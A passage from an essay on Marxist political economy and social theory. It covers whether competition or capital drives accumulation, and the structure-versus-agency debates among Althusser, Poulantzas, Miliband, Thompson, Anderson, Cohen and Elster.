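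Marx's claims about costs and accumulation require only that owners across a trade be interchangeable. This assumption lets him explain why cloth became cheaper without studying each weaver's life, but it doesn't justify claims about how any particular weaver treated his workers.

### Whether the role excuses the person

In the preface, Marx wrote that his approach gives less reason than any other to hold an individual responsible for the relations that have made him what he is socially, even if he rises above them in his own mind. This statement concerns only responsibility for those relations. A Manchester owner in 1840 had not invented wage labour or deprived his workers' grandparents of their land, but he could still be responsible for what he did in his own mill. Eskrigge may have needed long hours to match his competitors, but competition did not force him, as a magistrate, to hear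 the case of a man accused of using Eskrigge's own relay scheme, whom he acquitted.

An obvious objection is that a capitalist can give up his role. Reddleman takes Marx's comparison of capital to a vampire to mean that the capitalist's thirst comes from competition, not choice, but a capitalist, unlike a vampire, can sell his mill and retire. A master spinner who sold up for £10,000 could spend £200 a year for fifty years without investing any of it, while a spinner on three shillings a day, six days a week, earned about £47 a year. The worker had no such way out because he owned nothing to live on. The pressure of the role is therefore a much better excuse for a worker who accepts long hours, even though this makes it harder for others to refuse them, than for the owner who demands them.

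The owner might reply that selling the mill would not help his workers, because the buyer would work them just as hard. This is true only to the extent that owners are interchangeable, and an owner with some slack can treat his workers better than his likely successor would. Even where the result would be the same, the reply is a weak excuse, just as a man who steals a bicycle is not innocent because another thief would have taken it.

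An owner also cannot use competition as an excuse for opposing a law that would bind all his rivals equally. He may lose customers if he shortens the day by himself, but not if he signs a petition. The 26 pottery firms asked Parliament to act, and Fielden campaigned for the ten-hour day, while the Ashworths fought it. The Ashworths could say, out of self-interest, that a shorter day would reduce their profits, but they could not claim that keeping quiet would have ruined them.

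Marx seems to have thought that such choices mattered. In the same preface, he told the ruling classes that their own interests, "apart from higher motives", required them to remove every obstacle to the working class's development that legislation could remove. He also praised the English factory inspectors for their competence and impartiality, and doubted that Germany could find people like them. He would have had little reason to write either passage if he had believed that people's roles determined everything they did.

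In 1883 Engels wrote to the German socialist Eduard Bernstein that he would never think of apologizing for having been a partner in a manufacturing firm. He could not have ended wage labour by resigning, and much of his income from the firm went to a cause that he thought would help end it. But for five years he had a say in how the firm treated the people who made its thread, and he shared responsibility for whatever the partners could have afforded to change, given the thread market.

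## Whether the pressure comes from competition or from capital itself

Engels's firm could treat its workers only as well as the thread market allowed. In chapter 24 of *Capital*, Marx attributed this kind of pressure to competition, which he said compels a capitalist to keep extending his capital. But he had just written that competition makes each capitalist feel laws already "immanent" in capitalist production, which suggests that competition only transmits pressure that originates there.

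Owners without rivals could stop accumulating if competition causes the pressure to do so, but they might have to continue if competition only transmits pressure that has another source.

### Real and apparent motions

In chapter 12, Marx wrote that nobody can analyse competition scientifically without first understanding "the inner nature of capital", just as nobody can make sense of the apparent motions of the heavenly bodies without knowing their real ones. Seen from the Earth, for example, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it appears to move backwards for some weeks. An astronomer can explain this only by knowing that the Earth, which moves faster on a smaller orbit, is overtaking Mars.

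Similarly, an owner whose rival cuts the price from 12d. to 10d. sees only the rival. On Marx's account, the price is falling because the article now takes less labour to make, and any owner who had found the new method would have had the same reason to cut his price. The comparison with planetary motion is a good guide to what to study first, but it understates what competition does, because the price cut costs the owner two shillings a day for every worker, while the apparent backward loop of Mars has no effect on the planet.

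Marx was more exact in the *Grundrisse*. Admirers of free competition described it as the free play of individuals because it had swept away guild rules, internal tariffs and similar restrictions. Marx replied that competition had freed capital, not individuals, who now had to live under conditions that none of them controlled. He wrote that separate capitals exert a "reciprocal compulsion" on one another. In an earlier notebook, he described competition as "the inner tendency as external necessity" and added that capital "exists and can only exist as many capitals".

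"External" and "inner" can therefore describe the same pressure, since the price cut comes from outside the firm that suffers it but from inside the trade. Mau (2019), in *Mute Compulsion*, adds that Marx changed his mind about competition. In the 1840s he treated it as the prime mover of capitalism, much as the economists did. He decided only in the *Grundrisse* that competition carries out capital's laws without creating them. He then planned to deal with competition after he had finished with capital in general, but he could not keep it out of volume 1, where Palermo lists twelve chapters in which the word appears.

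None of this explains why sellers in a capitalist economy put so much pressure on one another. Medieval craftsmen also sold similar goods in the same town, but they didn't have to change their methods every few years. Marx's readers disagree about what explains the difference.

### Value as an "automatic subject"

Some readers trace the pressure to M–C–M′, the circuit in which a merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. In chapter 4 of *Capital*, Marx wrote as if value itself carried out this circuit, taking the form of money, then of cotton, and increasing its own size. He called value an "automatic subject" and joked that it lays golden eggs. The 1887 English translation leaves out the phrase "automatic subject" and says only that value takes on "an automatically active character".

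In G. W. F. Hegel's philosophy, history is the development of Spirit, a subject that creates the social world and gradually comes to recognize itself in it. Some Marxists, most famously Georg Lukács in 1923, identified this subject with the working class. Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago, argued in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) that Marx had identified it with capital. Postone's Subject is a set of social relations, not a person or group. People create these relations through their work and then cannot control them. Unlike Hegel's Spirit, this Subject has no consciousness, and it exists only in capitalism.

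Postone thought that these relations generate their own pressure, which he compared to a treadmill. In the chapter 12 example, a day's labour adds 6s. of value whether it produces 12 articles under the old method or 24 under the new one. Once every firm has adopted the new method, workers make twice as many articles an hour but no more value, and the higher output becomes the norm. A firm that wants to gain again has to find another improvement, which will become the norm in turn.

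But the price in this example falls to 9d. because rival owners undercut one another. A single owner who controlled the whole trade could make the usual number of articles with half the workers and still charge a shilling.

Michael Heinrich, a German political scientist, reads Marx's phrase "automatic subject" more cautiously in his introduction to the three volumes of *Capital*. He points out that the phrase is paradoxical, since an automaton is lifeless but a subject determines a process. He takes it to describe the odd structure of M–C–M′, in which people serve the growth of a sum of money. Value grows only if capitalists pursue its growth, and competition forces each of them to do so under threat of ruin.

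Heinrich's version is easier to defend because it does not attribute all the pressure to M–C–M′. The formula explains why owners accumulate money rather than, say, cattle or servants, and why no amount is ever enough, but it does not explain what an owner would suffer if he stopped.

### Dependence on the market

Robert Brenner, an American historian, and Ellen Meiksins Wood, a political theorist, traced the pressure to how people get what they need to live. Economists often treat the market as an opportunity. Mau quotes Milton Friedman's remark that a household "always has the alternative of producing directly for itself", so it will trade only if it gains by trading. If so, a rival's low price could not force producers to do anything, because a peasant who could no longer sell his corn at a profit could eat it instead. Brenner and Wood asked when and why producers lost this alternative.

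Brenner's answer, first published in 1976, concerns the English countryside after the Black Death. By the fifteenth century, English peasants had largely freed themselves from serfdom, but many had no secure right to their land. Landlords could raise the charge for taking over a holding, merge small farms, and lease them to larger tenants at market rents. French peasants more often inherited their land at fixed rents, and the crown protected them, partly because it taxed them.

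Suppose an English tenant grows corn worth £100, spends £60 on growing it, pays £20 in rent and lives on the remaining £20. A neighbour drains his land better and gets a crop worth £120 for the same outlay. The neighbour could rent the tenant's farm for £35 and still keep £25. When the lease runs out, the landlord can therefore ask for £35, which would leave the tenant with £5 unless he improves his methods too. A French peasant whose rent stayed at £20 by custom could keep farming as before.

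Nobody in this account has to start with a desire for endless gain, since the tenant only wants to keep his farm. Wood stressed that tenants like him were already forced to compete before most country people worked for wages, and that those who lost their farms helped form the class of wage workers.

Historians dispute how well England fits this account. Robert Allen argued in *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992) that small farmers with fairly secure holdings achieved much of the seventeenth-century rise in English corn yields. If he is right, these farmers improved their methods presumably because it was profitable, and insecurity explains less of the growth than Brenner thought. Allen's evidence is weaker against the narrower claim that a producer who must win a lease or a customer to survive cannot ignore a more efficient rival for long.

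### Power over workers and owners

Palermo sees competition as part of the relation between classes, not just a contest among owners. Workers compete too. A spinner can leave any one mill, but he has to work for some mill because he has nothing else to live on, and other spinners who need the job limit what he can ask for. Mill owners compete by getting as much work as they can for the wages they pay. Competition therefore keeps workers selling their labour-power and owners making the most of it.

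Palermo also argues that competition only shares out a surplus that already exists, and cannot explain why there is any profit to compete for. Take two firms with capitals of £500 each, one with a surplus of £90 and the other with £250. Competition can move prices until both earn the average of 34%, but it does not explain where their combined surplus of £340 came from. Palermo quotes Marx, who wrote that without such a source the average profit would be "the average of nothing", and could just as well be 1,000% as 10%.

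This goes too far even by his own account, because he says that competition regulates wages and the length of the working day, which affect the size of the surplus. When mills lengthened the day to keep up with one another, the total surplus could grow as well as a mill's share of it. The argument also doesn't explain why owners reinvest their profits, since they could spend a surplus that comes from unpaid labour on luxuries instead.

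Mau takes his title from chapter 28 of *Capital*, where Marx wrote that the "mute compulsion of economic relations" ("dull compulsion" in older translations) secures the capitalist's command over the worker. Violence played a large part in separating people from the land, but employers seldom need it afterwards, because people with no land or tools will come looking for work. Mau calls this economic power. It differs from force and persuasion because it controls people by changing what they have to do to get food and shelter.

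Mau distinguishes vertical relations, between those who control the means of production and those who do not, from horizontal relations among firms and among workers. He argues that neither kind reduces to the other. The market affects the two classes differently, since an owner goes there to make a profit and a worker to survive. It also gives the owner power while putting pressure on him. He has to cut costs, and he can do so because he can hire people who need the wage and will accept his orders.

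To show that class rule does not require a market in goods, Mau imagines a ruling class divided into independent units, which we can picture as large estates. The workers own no land. Each estate produces everything it needs and pays its workers in food and housing. Workers can choose their employer, so the estates may compete for them by offering better conditions. But no estate sells anything, so none can undercut another, and an estate with outdated methods can survive as long as its workers stay.

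### One firm and no rivals

A harder test keeps the wages and the sales but removes the rivals. Suppose one firm owns every farm, mine and factory in the world. It pays its workers in money, which they spend on its products, and nobody can start a competing firm. For simplicity, suppose it grows only corn, with the figures from the discussion of Okishio's theorem. Each year it sows 40 quarters and pays ten workers enough to buy 4 quarters each, at £1 a quarter. It harvests 100 quarters, which leaves 20 for the owners.

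The owners can eat those 20 quarters every year indefinitely. The newer method, which uses more seed and fewer workers, would give them 25 quarters, so they have a reason to adopt it, but they still get 20 if they don't. In the version of the example with rivals and money prices, a farmer who kept the old method saw his return fall from 25% to 6%.

Even M–C–M′ is hard to find here. The firm pays £40 in wages and gets the same £40 back when the workers buy corn. If it doubles the price, it still gets £40, and the workers eat half as much. It can price the other 60 quarters only in its own account books, because it has no independent buyers. Marx came to a similar conclusion in the *Grundrisse*, where he called a universal capital, with no other capitals to exchange with, a "non-thing". In chapter 25 of *Capital*, though, he wrote that centralization in a given society could continue until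 one capitalist or company held all its capital, and he did not suggest that this would then stop being capital. That owner could still have foreign rivals, so the two statements may not conflict.

Postone's theory leaves the most room for pressure on this firm. He thought that once the law of value existed, an administration could in principle enforce it without a market, so he could criticize the Soviet Union in the same terms as Western capitalism. The firm's head office could compare each farm with the average and punish those that fell behind, and output per hour would keep rising. Mau objects that official coercion would then have replaced the market's mute compulsion, and he doubts that we should still call such a society capitalist. Head office could also abandon the targets without risking ruin, so it is unclear who would make it enforce them.

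Heinrich's reading implies that the owners could stop accumulating, because they would no longer face the threat that makes endless growth compulsory. Brenner and Wood's account implies the same, because although the workers would depend entirely on the firm, the firm would not have to win a lease or a customer from anyone. Its owners would be rather like feudal lords, who could get richer by squeezing their peasants and had much less need to improve how they farmed.

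For Palermo and Mau, owners would keep their power over workers even if the pressure on owners ended. That power would probably increase, because a worker who quarrelled with the firm could not go to another employer. But both hold that competition is essential to capitalism, so they would have to describe the result as exploitation under some other system.

Except on Postone's theory, then, accumulation would become optional for a single world firm. It might still continue. Robert Owen's partners wanted far more profit than they needed to stay in business, and the heads of a world firm might want monuments or bigger harvests. Marx could leave the capitalist's personality out of his theory because rivals would punish an owner who stopped accumulating. Without rivals, the outcome would depend on who the owners were, so we would have to study them closely to understand the firm.

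The nearest real case is the Soviet Union, where the state employed most of the industrial workforce and invested heavily from the late 1920s. Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist writer, argued that the Soviet economy, considered by itself, contained nothing like the pressure Marx described, and that military competition with the West supplied it. Stalin gave a similar reason in 1931, when he told industrial managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and that its enemies would crush it unless it caught up in ten. This suggests that rivals other than firms can force accumulation. But Soviet leaders also had other aims, and they had a reason to exaggerate the foreign threat.

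Suppose also that there is competition but no wage labor: 10,000 weavers each own a loom, live by selling cloth and hire nobody. A cheaper method still threatens the weavers who do not adopt it, so competition is enough to make them cut costs. But one person can mind only a few looms, so a successful weaver has limited use for more capital until other weavers lose their looms and need a job. Accumulation on the scale Marx described therefore requires people who have to work for somebody else, as well as competition.

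### Whether calling capital a subject is a kind of fetishism

An obvious objection to Marx's description of value as an "automatic subject" is that it repeats, in philosophical language, the error he criticised in chapter 1 of *Capital* as fetishism, which is treating a relation among people as a property of a thing. Money in a bank, for example, seems to grow by itself, as a pear tree bears pears, although the interest comes out of what borrowers and their workers produce. But Marx's remark that value lays golden eggs suggests that he was at least partly joking, and in the following chapters he traced the increase in value to surplus labour.

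One reply is that the inversion is real in its effects. Mau separates what happens in practice from what people believe about it. In a market economy, people do deal with each other through the things they sell. Most hand-loom weavers had probably never met a power-loom owner, but their cloth still lost half its value. Understanding that other people's decisions had caused this would not have raised their earnings. Mau keeps the word "fetishism" for the mistaken belief that goods have value by nature, the way they have weight.

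This reply shows that people can create a pressure that none of them controls, but not that capital wants anything or could do anything without them. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. It can make a driver late, but it consists entirely of people braking because the car in front has braked. Postone avoided the cruder mistake of attributing wants to capital, because he denied that his Subject had a mind. The objection is stronger against his claim that the law of value could outlive the market, because he did not explain what would then make anyone obey it.

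## The Marxist dispute over structure and human agency

From the 1960s to the 1980s, Marxists in France and Britain argued about how far they could extend Marx's treatment of the capitalist. A mill owner who ignores cheaper rivals loses money and may lose his mill. Judges, ministers and schoolteachers have no such rivals, yet many Marxists have held that they too do what their positions require, whatever they personally want. Some have made a similar claim about history as a whole. The argument was bitter because the answer affected how Marxists explained Stalin and what they expected from a socialist government.

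### Places and their occupants

In the mid-1960s Louis Althusser, a philosophy teacher in Paris and member of the French Communist Party, studied *Capital* with a group of younger philosophers, including Étienne Balibar. Their work produced the best-known version of the wider claim. *Reading Capital* (Althusser and Balibar 1968) started from the relations of production, the arrangement by which some people control land, tools and materials and others work with them. Althusser wrote that these relations determine "the places and functions" that people take up in production, and that the people are never more than the occupants of those places. He adopted Marx's word *Träger*, or bearers, in the sense of "supports".

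Althusser denied that relations of production are just relations between people, since they also depend on who holds the machines. A spinner and his employer may be old friends, but nothing about their friendship would tell us which of them owns the mill and which needs a wage. Althusser wrote that the relations themselves are the true "subjects" of production, but immediately added that a relation cannot really be a subject. He was therefore not treating capital as a person who acts in place of the mill owner.

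Althusser thought that Marx had discovered a new kind of cause without having a name for it. Earlier philosophers had two models of causation. In the first, one thing acts on another, as when one billiard ball hits a second. In the other, which Althusser found in Leibniz and Hegel, every part of a society expresses the same inner principle, so that Roman law, religion and politics all express one idea of the legal person. Althusser proposed that a structure acts on its parts in a third way, which he called structural causality. It is roughly how a pinned knight in chess cannot move because of where the other pieces stand, though none has touched it. Althusser argued that an economist can study every price and wage without seeing such a structure, just as people watched bodies fall for centuries without seeing the law of attraction.

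Readers often miss a qualification in Althusser's sentence about occupants. He said that people are only occupants *in so far as* they support functions in production. Taken strictly, this is almost true by definition and amounts to little more than Marx's decision to leave personal differences out of his theory. But Althusser also said that only a naive observer would take "concrete individuals" for the real subjects of production, and many readers understood him to mean that what people want makes no difference to what happens. That stronger claim needs evidence about what people do when their aims conflict with their positions, and *Reading Capital*, a work of philosophy, contains almost none.

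### Overdetermination and the last instance

Althusser did not believe that the economy settles everything by itself. In *Contradiction and Overdetermination* (1962), he asked why a socialist revolution had succeeded in Russia, the most backward of the great powers. If the conflict between capital and labour were enough, a revolution should have succeeded first where that conflict was most developed. The German Social Democrats of the late nineteenth century had expected this, because their country's economy and their own vote were both growing fast.

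Russia combined many conflicts. The Putilov works in Petrograd, with 40,000 workers, was the largest factory in the world, while much of the countryside was still medieval. Peasants were in conflict with landlords, and colonized peoples with the empire. The great landowners supported the Tsar, some of the lesser nobles conspired against him, and the big capitalists opposed him. The revolutionaries had studied Western politics in exile and had gone through what Althusser called a dress rehearsal in 1905. Then the war came. At the decisive moment, the British and French ruling classes, who wanted to be rid of the Tsar, unintentionally helped the revolution.

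These conflicts had different origins, and Althusser argued that the conflict between capital and labour could not have caused a revolution without the others, which also changed its form. He called a conflict of this kind overdetermined, a word he borrowed from psychoanalysis. None of the causes he described was sufficient alone, whereas English-speaking philosophers usually apply the word to an event with two causes that would each have been sufficient, such as the death of a man hit by two fatal bullets.

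Overdetermination can also prevent a revolution. Germany had a powerful state, a nationalist lower middle class and a bourgeoisie that had given up its political ambitions in return for Bismarck's protection, and all three held back revolution there. Althusser added that beliefs and customs can outlast a change in who owns the factories. He thought Marxists who ignored this could not explain how the Russian people had put up with Stalin's crimes.

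Althusser still wanted to keep a special place for the economy. In 1890 Engels had complained about young Marxists who treated the economy as the only cause. He said that he and Marx had claimed only that production is decisive "in the last instance". His example was Brandenburg, one of many small states in northern Germany. He thought only a pedant would say that economic necessity had made Brandenburg, rather than another of these states, a great power, when its entanglement with Poland had mattered so much. Althusser agreed, and wrote that "the lonely hour of the 'last instance' never comes", meaning that the economy always acts together with politics, beliefs and foreign affairs.

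If that hour never comes, it is hard to see what it means for the economy to determine society in the last instance. In his part of Althusser and Balibar's book, Balibar answered that the economy determines which part of a society dominates the rest, and that the dominant part need not be the economy itself. His evidence was Marx's comparison of feudal rent with wages. A serf who works three days a week on his own strip of land and three on his lord's has his own land and tools, so he could stay at home if the lord had no armed men. The lord can get his three days only by pressure that is "other than economic". A spinner does his necessary and his surplus labour in the same shift at the same machine, and he turns up because he has nothing else to live on. Political power therefore dominates under feudalism and the economy under capitalism, and in both cases the reason is who holds the means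 of production.

This turns a slogan into a claim historians can check. Lords should need force where peasants hold land, and employers should need less of it where workers hold none. Marx's story of a Mr Peel fits well. In it, Peel took 3,000 workers to Western Australia, where land was easy to get, and was soon left without a servant to fetch him water. But the argument explains only why a lord needed armed men, not whom they fought or what the priests preached, so it supports a much narrower claim than that the economy explains history.

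### A process without a subject

Althusser described history as a "process without a subject". He defended this view in *Réponse à John Lewis* (1973), a reply to a British communist who held that man makes history. Althusser said he understood what it meant for a carpenter to make a table out of wood, which the carpenter did not make. But on Lewis's account, man makes history out of earlier history that he also made, and Althusser thought only a god could do that.

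Althusser preferred to say that the masses make history and that class struggle is its motor. He also rejected the idea that classes exist first and then begin to fight, like two football teams that arrive separately for a match. A class of employers exists only by employing people who have to sell their labour, so the conflict exists as soon as the classes do.

Althusser accepted that people make choices. He thought there were millions of subjects *in* history, ordinary people acting with their own aims, but no Subject *of* history, a single agent such as Humanity whose purpose the whole story fulfils. The fall in the price of an article in Marx's example, from a shilling to 9d., is a small illustration, since every owner acted deliberately but nobody aimed at the result.

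In his 1890 letter, Engels tried to explain how the economy could prevail. He wrote that each person's will obstructs everyone else's, and that the result is something nobody willed. In an appendix to his essay on Russia, Althusser objected that this argument would "no longer answer to our critical needs". He was right, because the argument does not explain why the unintended results should tend in one direction. Competition provides a reason in the case of firms, since owners with high costs lose money. Althusser did not offer a comparable reason for history as a whole.

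### Who governs, and what the state does

The claim that positions matter more than people could readily be applied to government. In 1969 Ralph Miliband, a political scientist in London, published *The State in Capitalist Society* to refute the view that power in Western democracies is widely shared. He showed that many ministers, senior officials and judges came from wealthy families or from business. In the United States, for example, more than 60% of cabinet members between 1889 and 1949 had been businessmen of some kind. He argued that such people tend to equate the interests of business with those of the country.

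Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist living in Paris and strongly influenced by Althusser, reviewed the book that autumn in *The Problem of the Capitalist State*. He warmly praised Miliband's evidence but thought Miliband had accepted his opponents' terms. They said that several competing elites governed, and Miliband replied with facts about who the elites were. In Poulantzas's view, he should have rejected the concept of elites.

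Poulantzas's deeper objection was that the state's relation to the capitalist class is "objective". He meant that the state's position in a capitalist society makes it serve capital, whoever staffs it. Social Theory Applied (2017) summarizes his view as holding that the overlap between politicians and capitalists is a coincidence. He likewise argued that company managers' class depends on their place in production, not on their motives.

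Poulantzas supported this with examples of states that capitalists had not run. Marx had described landed aristocrats governing industrial England, and Prussian landowners governing Germany under Bismarck. In France, Louis Bonaparte seized power in 1851 and silenced the parliament where the bourgeoisie had its spokesmen, but French capitalism flourished under him. According to Viewpoint Magazine's *Bernstein in Seattle* (2016), Poulantzas thought Bonaparte's regime showed that officials' origins and friendships could not explain what the state did.

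Miliband replied in *The Capitalist State* that he had repeatedly mentioned the limits the system places on any government, though perhaps he should have stressed them more. He had examined motives partly to show that they were not decisive. He argued that modern managers can achieve their aims only by making profits, but that readers who already believe in public-spirited corporations will not accept this unless somebody examines what managers want. But he thought Poulantzas had gone much too far the other way, into a "structural super-determinism" in which the constraints are absolutely compelling and the people in charge of the state merely carry out what the system requires.

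Miliband thought this view was dangerous as well as wrong, because it implies that there is no real difference between a capitalist state run by constitutional politicians and one run by fascists. The Communist International reasoned like this around 1930 and fatally underestimated what a Nazi victory would mean for German workers. Miliband, who had fled Belgium as a Jewish refugee in 1940, felt this strongly. Viewpoint Magazine reports that Miliband (1973) toned down his review of Poulantzas's own book at the editor's request, and that the published version was still harsh.

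They also disagreed about the evidence from France. Poulantzas suggested that Marx had considered Bonapartism characteristic of every capitalist state. Miliband knew of no text in which Marx said so, and quoted one in which Marx called it the only possible government at a time when the bourgeoisie could no longer rule France and the workers could not yet do so. Engels had come closer to Poulantzas's view in 1866, when he called Bonapartism the modern bourgeoisie's real religion in a letter. In any case, three or four regimes that suited capital without being run by capitalists show that capitalists need not staff the state, but not that staffing makes no difference.

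The best test is to change the government while keeping the economy fixed, and later history provides some rough examples. In 1981 French voters elected a socialist president, François Mitterrand, whose government nationalized most of the banks and several large industrial companies and raised wages and pensions. Inflation stayed high, the trade deficit grew and money left the country. In March 1983, after devaluing the franc for the third time, the government turned to austerity. Poulantzas could have claimed this as support, since the policy changed under the same president and prime minister.

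But German industry stayed mostly in private hands after 1933, and the change of government decided whether trade unionists, communists and Jews lived or died. Poulantzas did not deny such differences, and wrote a long book about fascism, but his general principle does not explain them. It is most plausible for a few matters, such as whether a government can frighten investors for long, and fails badly as an account of everything a state does. Poulantzas returned to the debate in 1976, after leaving both of Miliband's articles unanswered.

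### Experience and the scale of people's goals

The British historian E. P. Thompson attacked Althusser on different grounds. His book *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) had described how weavers, croppers and labourers came to see themselves as a class between the 1790s and the 1830s. Jacobin's *E. P. Thompson Saw the Unmaking of the Working Class* (2024) explains that Thompson defined class as this process, so people's positions in production did not by themselves make them a class. In *The Poverty of Theory* (1978), Thompson compared Althusser's system to an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets in which gears determine every movement.

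He complained above all that Althusser had no category for experience. People who lose their livelihood make sense of the loss with the ideas they already have, and because these ideas differ, so do their responses. In 1812 the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, whose employers were undercutting the old standards of work, could appeal to a tradition of regulation. Some broke frames at night, while others collected money and petitioned Parliament for a law. We could not predict either response from the knitters' positions in the hosiery trade alone.

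Thompson also thought that Althusser had confused empirical work with empiricism, the belief that facts need no interpretation. Generation Online's *The poverty of criticism* highlights this charge in its notes on the essay. A historian brings questions to the evidence and can be proved wrong by it, but Thompson could not see what would ever count as evidence against Althusser. Thompson also criticised Marx, who in his view had spent so long arguing with economists that *Capital* describes the logic of capital but leaves out the law, families and moral ideas of any actual capitalist society.

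Thompson treated Althusser's theory as Stalinism in philosophical form. He had left the Communist Party in 1956, and his widow, the historian Dorothy Thompson, later wrote that he was attacking assumptions that people could use to justify the old parties' methods. The accusation was unfair to Althusser himself, who had asked as early as 1962 how communists could have tolerated Stalin's crimes, and who criticized the leaders of his own party in *Le Monde* two months after Thompson finished the essay. Dorothy Thompson admitted that the essay has many shortcomings as theory, since it defends the writing of history more than it offers an alternative to Althusser.

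Perry Anderson, the editor of *New Left Review*, replied in *Arguments Within English Marxism* (1980). He noticed that "agent" has two opposite meanings. It can be somebody who starts things, or somebody who acts for another, as an estate agent does. Thompson meant the first and Althusser came close to the second. Anderson suggested asking what people are trying to achieve, and distinguished three sorts of goal:

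- Private goals, such as farming a plot, choosing a husband or wife, or running a household. People pursue these within the society they find, and mostly keep it going by doing so.
- Public goals, such as winning a war, founding a church or passing a law. These are much larger, but the people who pursue them rarely want to change the basic organization of society.
- Projects to remake society as a whole according to a plan. Anderson thought these were very rare before the American and French revolutions, and that the socialist movement was the first to pursue them with a theory of how society worked.

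Distinguishing between kinds of goals helps explain how British mill owners differed. An owner who reinvested his profit to keep up with competitors had a private goal. John Fielden had a public one when he campaigned for the ten-hour day, and Robert Owen had a plan for society, in which cooperative villages would replace the whole competitive system. Calling all three agents, or all three bearers, hides these differences. Anderson concluded that how much control people have over their society varies from one period to another, so neither Thompson nor Althusser could settle the question by a general principle.

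Anderson also pointed out that experience can mean living through something or learning from it, and that people often learn the wrong lesson. This considerably weakens Thompson's appeal to experience, since English workers who lived through the same wage cuts drew very different conclusions about whom to blame.

However, the size of a goal is a poor guide to the size of its effects. Couples who each decided to have fewer children transformed European societies without intending to, while Owen's villages collapsed within a few years. Anderson's classification helps identify what people were trying to do, but it does not explain why private decisions so often add up to a definite pattern, the question Marx meant his theory of competition to answer.

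### Explaining a thing by its effects

The analytical Marxists, a group of philosophers and social scientists, tried to restate Marx's theory in clear and testable terms. G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher working in London, began the movement with *Karl Marx's Theory of History* in 1978. He rejected Thompson's view of class, arguing that we can define a class by its position without assuming how its members will come to think. But his main concern was a puzzle about causes.

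Marx held that the economy explains the law, yet the law also affects the economy. Factory owners could hardly operate if courts did not protect their property. Cohen reconciled these claims by arguing that the law's effect on the economy explains the law. On his account, courts protect property because doing so keeps the economic system stable. He called this functional explanation, in which a thing exists because of what it does. Biologists explain birds' hollow bones in the same way, by saying that they help birds fly.

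An effect cannot bring about its own cause, so Cohen explained birds' hollow bones by a fact that held before they developed, that birds would fly better if they had them. A functional explanation of this kind is correct if features of that sort tend to appear wherever they would have that sort of effect. Cohen argued that a society has its relations of production because they suit the growth of its productive powers, and its laws and politics because they stabilize those relations.

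Cohen admitted that Marxists did not have a good account of *how* useful laws come into being, but he did not think this was fatal. Naturalists before Darwin had good reason to believe that animals have certain organs because those organs are useful, even though they did not know about natural selection.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian philosopher and social scientist, thought this demanded much too little of Marxists. Suppose that wherever there are mills, preachers praise hard work, and that this helps the mill owners. The owners may have paid for the chapels, or an older religious tradition may have produced both the preachers and the owners. In the second case, the benefit explains nothing. Elster argued that we can tell these cases apart only by finding the steps that lead from the benefit back to the preaching, and that each step must consist of things people do. Cohen replied that comparisons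 can also help, such as checking whether the preaching stopped in places where it was no longer useful.

Cohen was right that evidence other than a mechanism can support a functional explanation. But biologists could compare thousands of species, while Marxists have perhaps a few dozen capitalist countries, which copy each other's laws. With so few independent cases, Elster's demand for a mechanism is difficult to avoid.

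### Competition as the mechanism

Elster set out the conditions that a complete functional explanation would need to meet. An example close to one of Cohen's helps to illustrate them. Suppose a country has 100 weaving mills, 20 of them very large. A yard of cloth costs 9d. to make in a large mill and 11d. in a small one, and sells for 10d. Thirty years later, nearly all the mills are large, and we want to explain why.

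1. The practice has a certain effect. Large mills have lower costs.
2. The effect benefits some group, in this case the owners of large mills, who make a penny a yard.
3. The people responsible did not intend the effect. One owner built a large mill to impress his neighbours, and another wanted jobs for his nephews.
4. The people who benefit do not recognize where the benefit comes from. The owners put their profits down to hard work.
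5. The benefit keeps the practice going. Owners of large mills have profits with which to build more of them, while owners of small mills lose a penny a yard and close.

Most functional explanations fail to meet the last condition, but competition meets it. Each step also consists of things that people do, as Elster required. Customers buy the cheaper cloth, banks refuse loans to owners who are losing money, and the profitable owners order more looms. If the owners do understand why large mills are profitable, the explanation is even simpler, because they build such mills on purpose.

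Selection among firms is weaker than this example suggests, since it can take decades and some badly run firms escape it. Elster himself doubted that markets stay stable long enough for selection to favor the best methods. But it is a real mechanism, and a Marxist who uses it can say what evidence would count against the explanation.

Elster criticized Marx's remark in volume 3 of *Capital* that banks lend to able men who have no money of their own, and that this strengthens the rule of capital by recruiting the best minds from the classes below. The effect may well be real, but it cannot explain the practice because it plays no part in keeping it going. A banker makes such a loan because he expects repayment with interest, and he would go on lending even if this weakened the rule of capital.

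### Why competition does not explain the state

The same argument would apply to the state only if there were many states and some disappeared because they served capital badly. States are too few and last too long for this. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states since 1816, of which 66 had disappeared, very few of them by conquest after 1945. Conquerors also targeted states with weak armies and bad locations. A rich capitalist country can afford a stronger army, so serving capital may help a state survive, but the connection is far weaker than the one between a weaver's costs and his survival.

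The American sociologist Fred Block suggested a better mechanism in 1977. Politicians need tax revenue and votes, and both depend on how much private owners invest. If owners dislike a policy, each may postpone a new factory or move money abroad, purely to protect himself. Jobs and revenue then fall, and the politicians either change course or lose office. Nobody has to conspire, and the politicians need not come from wealthy families. The French reversal of 1983 fits this account quite well. Block's mechanism also supplies the steps that Elster asked for in Poulantzas's "objective" relation.

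Block's mechanism only partly supports Poulantzas's view. Investors punish policies that they *expect* to reduce their profits, and they may be wrong about what is good for them. Many mill owners expected the ten-hour day to ruin them. If Parliament had acted only to keep their confidence, it would not have passed the Factory Acts, which Marxists often cite as a case of the state protecting capital from itself. The mechanism explains why governments defer to what owners currently believe, but not why they would do what the system needs when owners believe something else. Block thought governments do this mainly in wars and depressions, when investors' confidence matters less and pressure from workers gives politicians a reason to act.

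Without a mechanism of that second sort, it is too easy to claim that the state serves capital. One can say that a government serves employers' short-term interests when it helps them and their long-term interests when it restrains them. Elster objected that a theory that can switch between the two fits any policy.

### Why it does not explain ideas

In a 1970 essay, Althusser argued that schools, churches and newspapers reproduce capitalism by teaching people the skills and obedience their positions require. He called these institutions ideological state apparatuses. In his review of Miliband, Poulantzas listed them as part of the state, along with unions, political parties and even, from a certain point of view, the family. Miliband objected that this hid an important difference between countries where the government controls such institutions and countries where it does not.

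Competition gives an owner a reason to train his own foremen, but little reason to protect capitalism as a whole by teaching workers in general to obey. A spinner who learns at school to respect his betters will respect any employer, so a mill owner who pays for the school faces the same problem as the potters, because his rivals benefit too.

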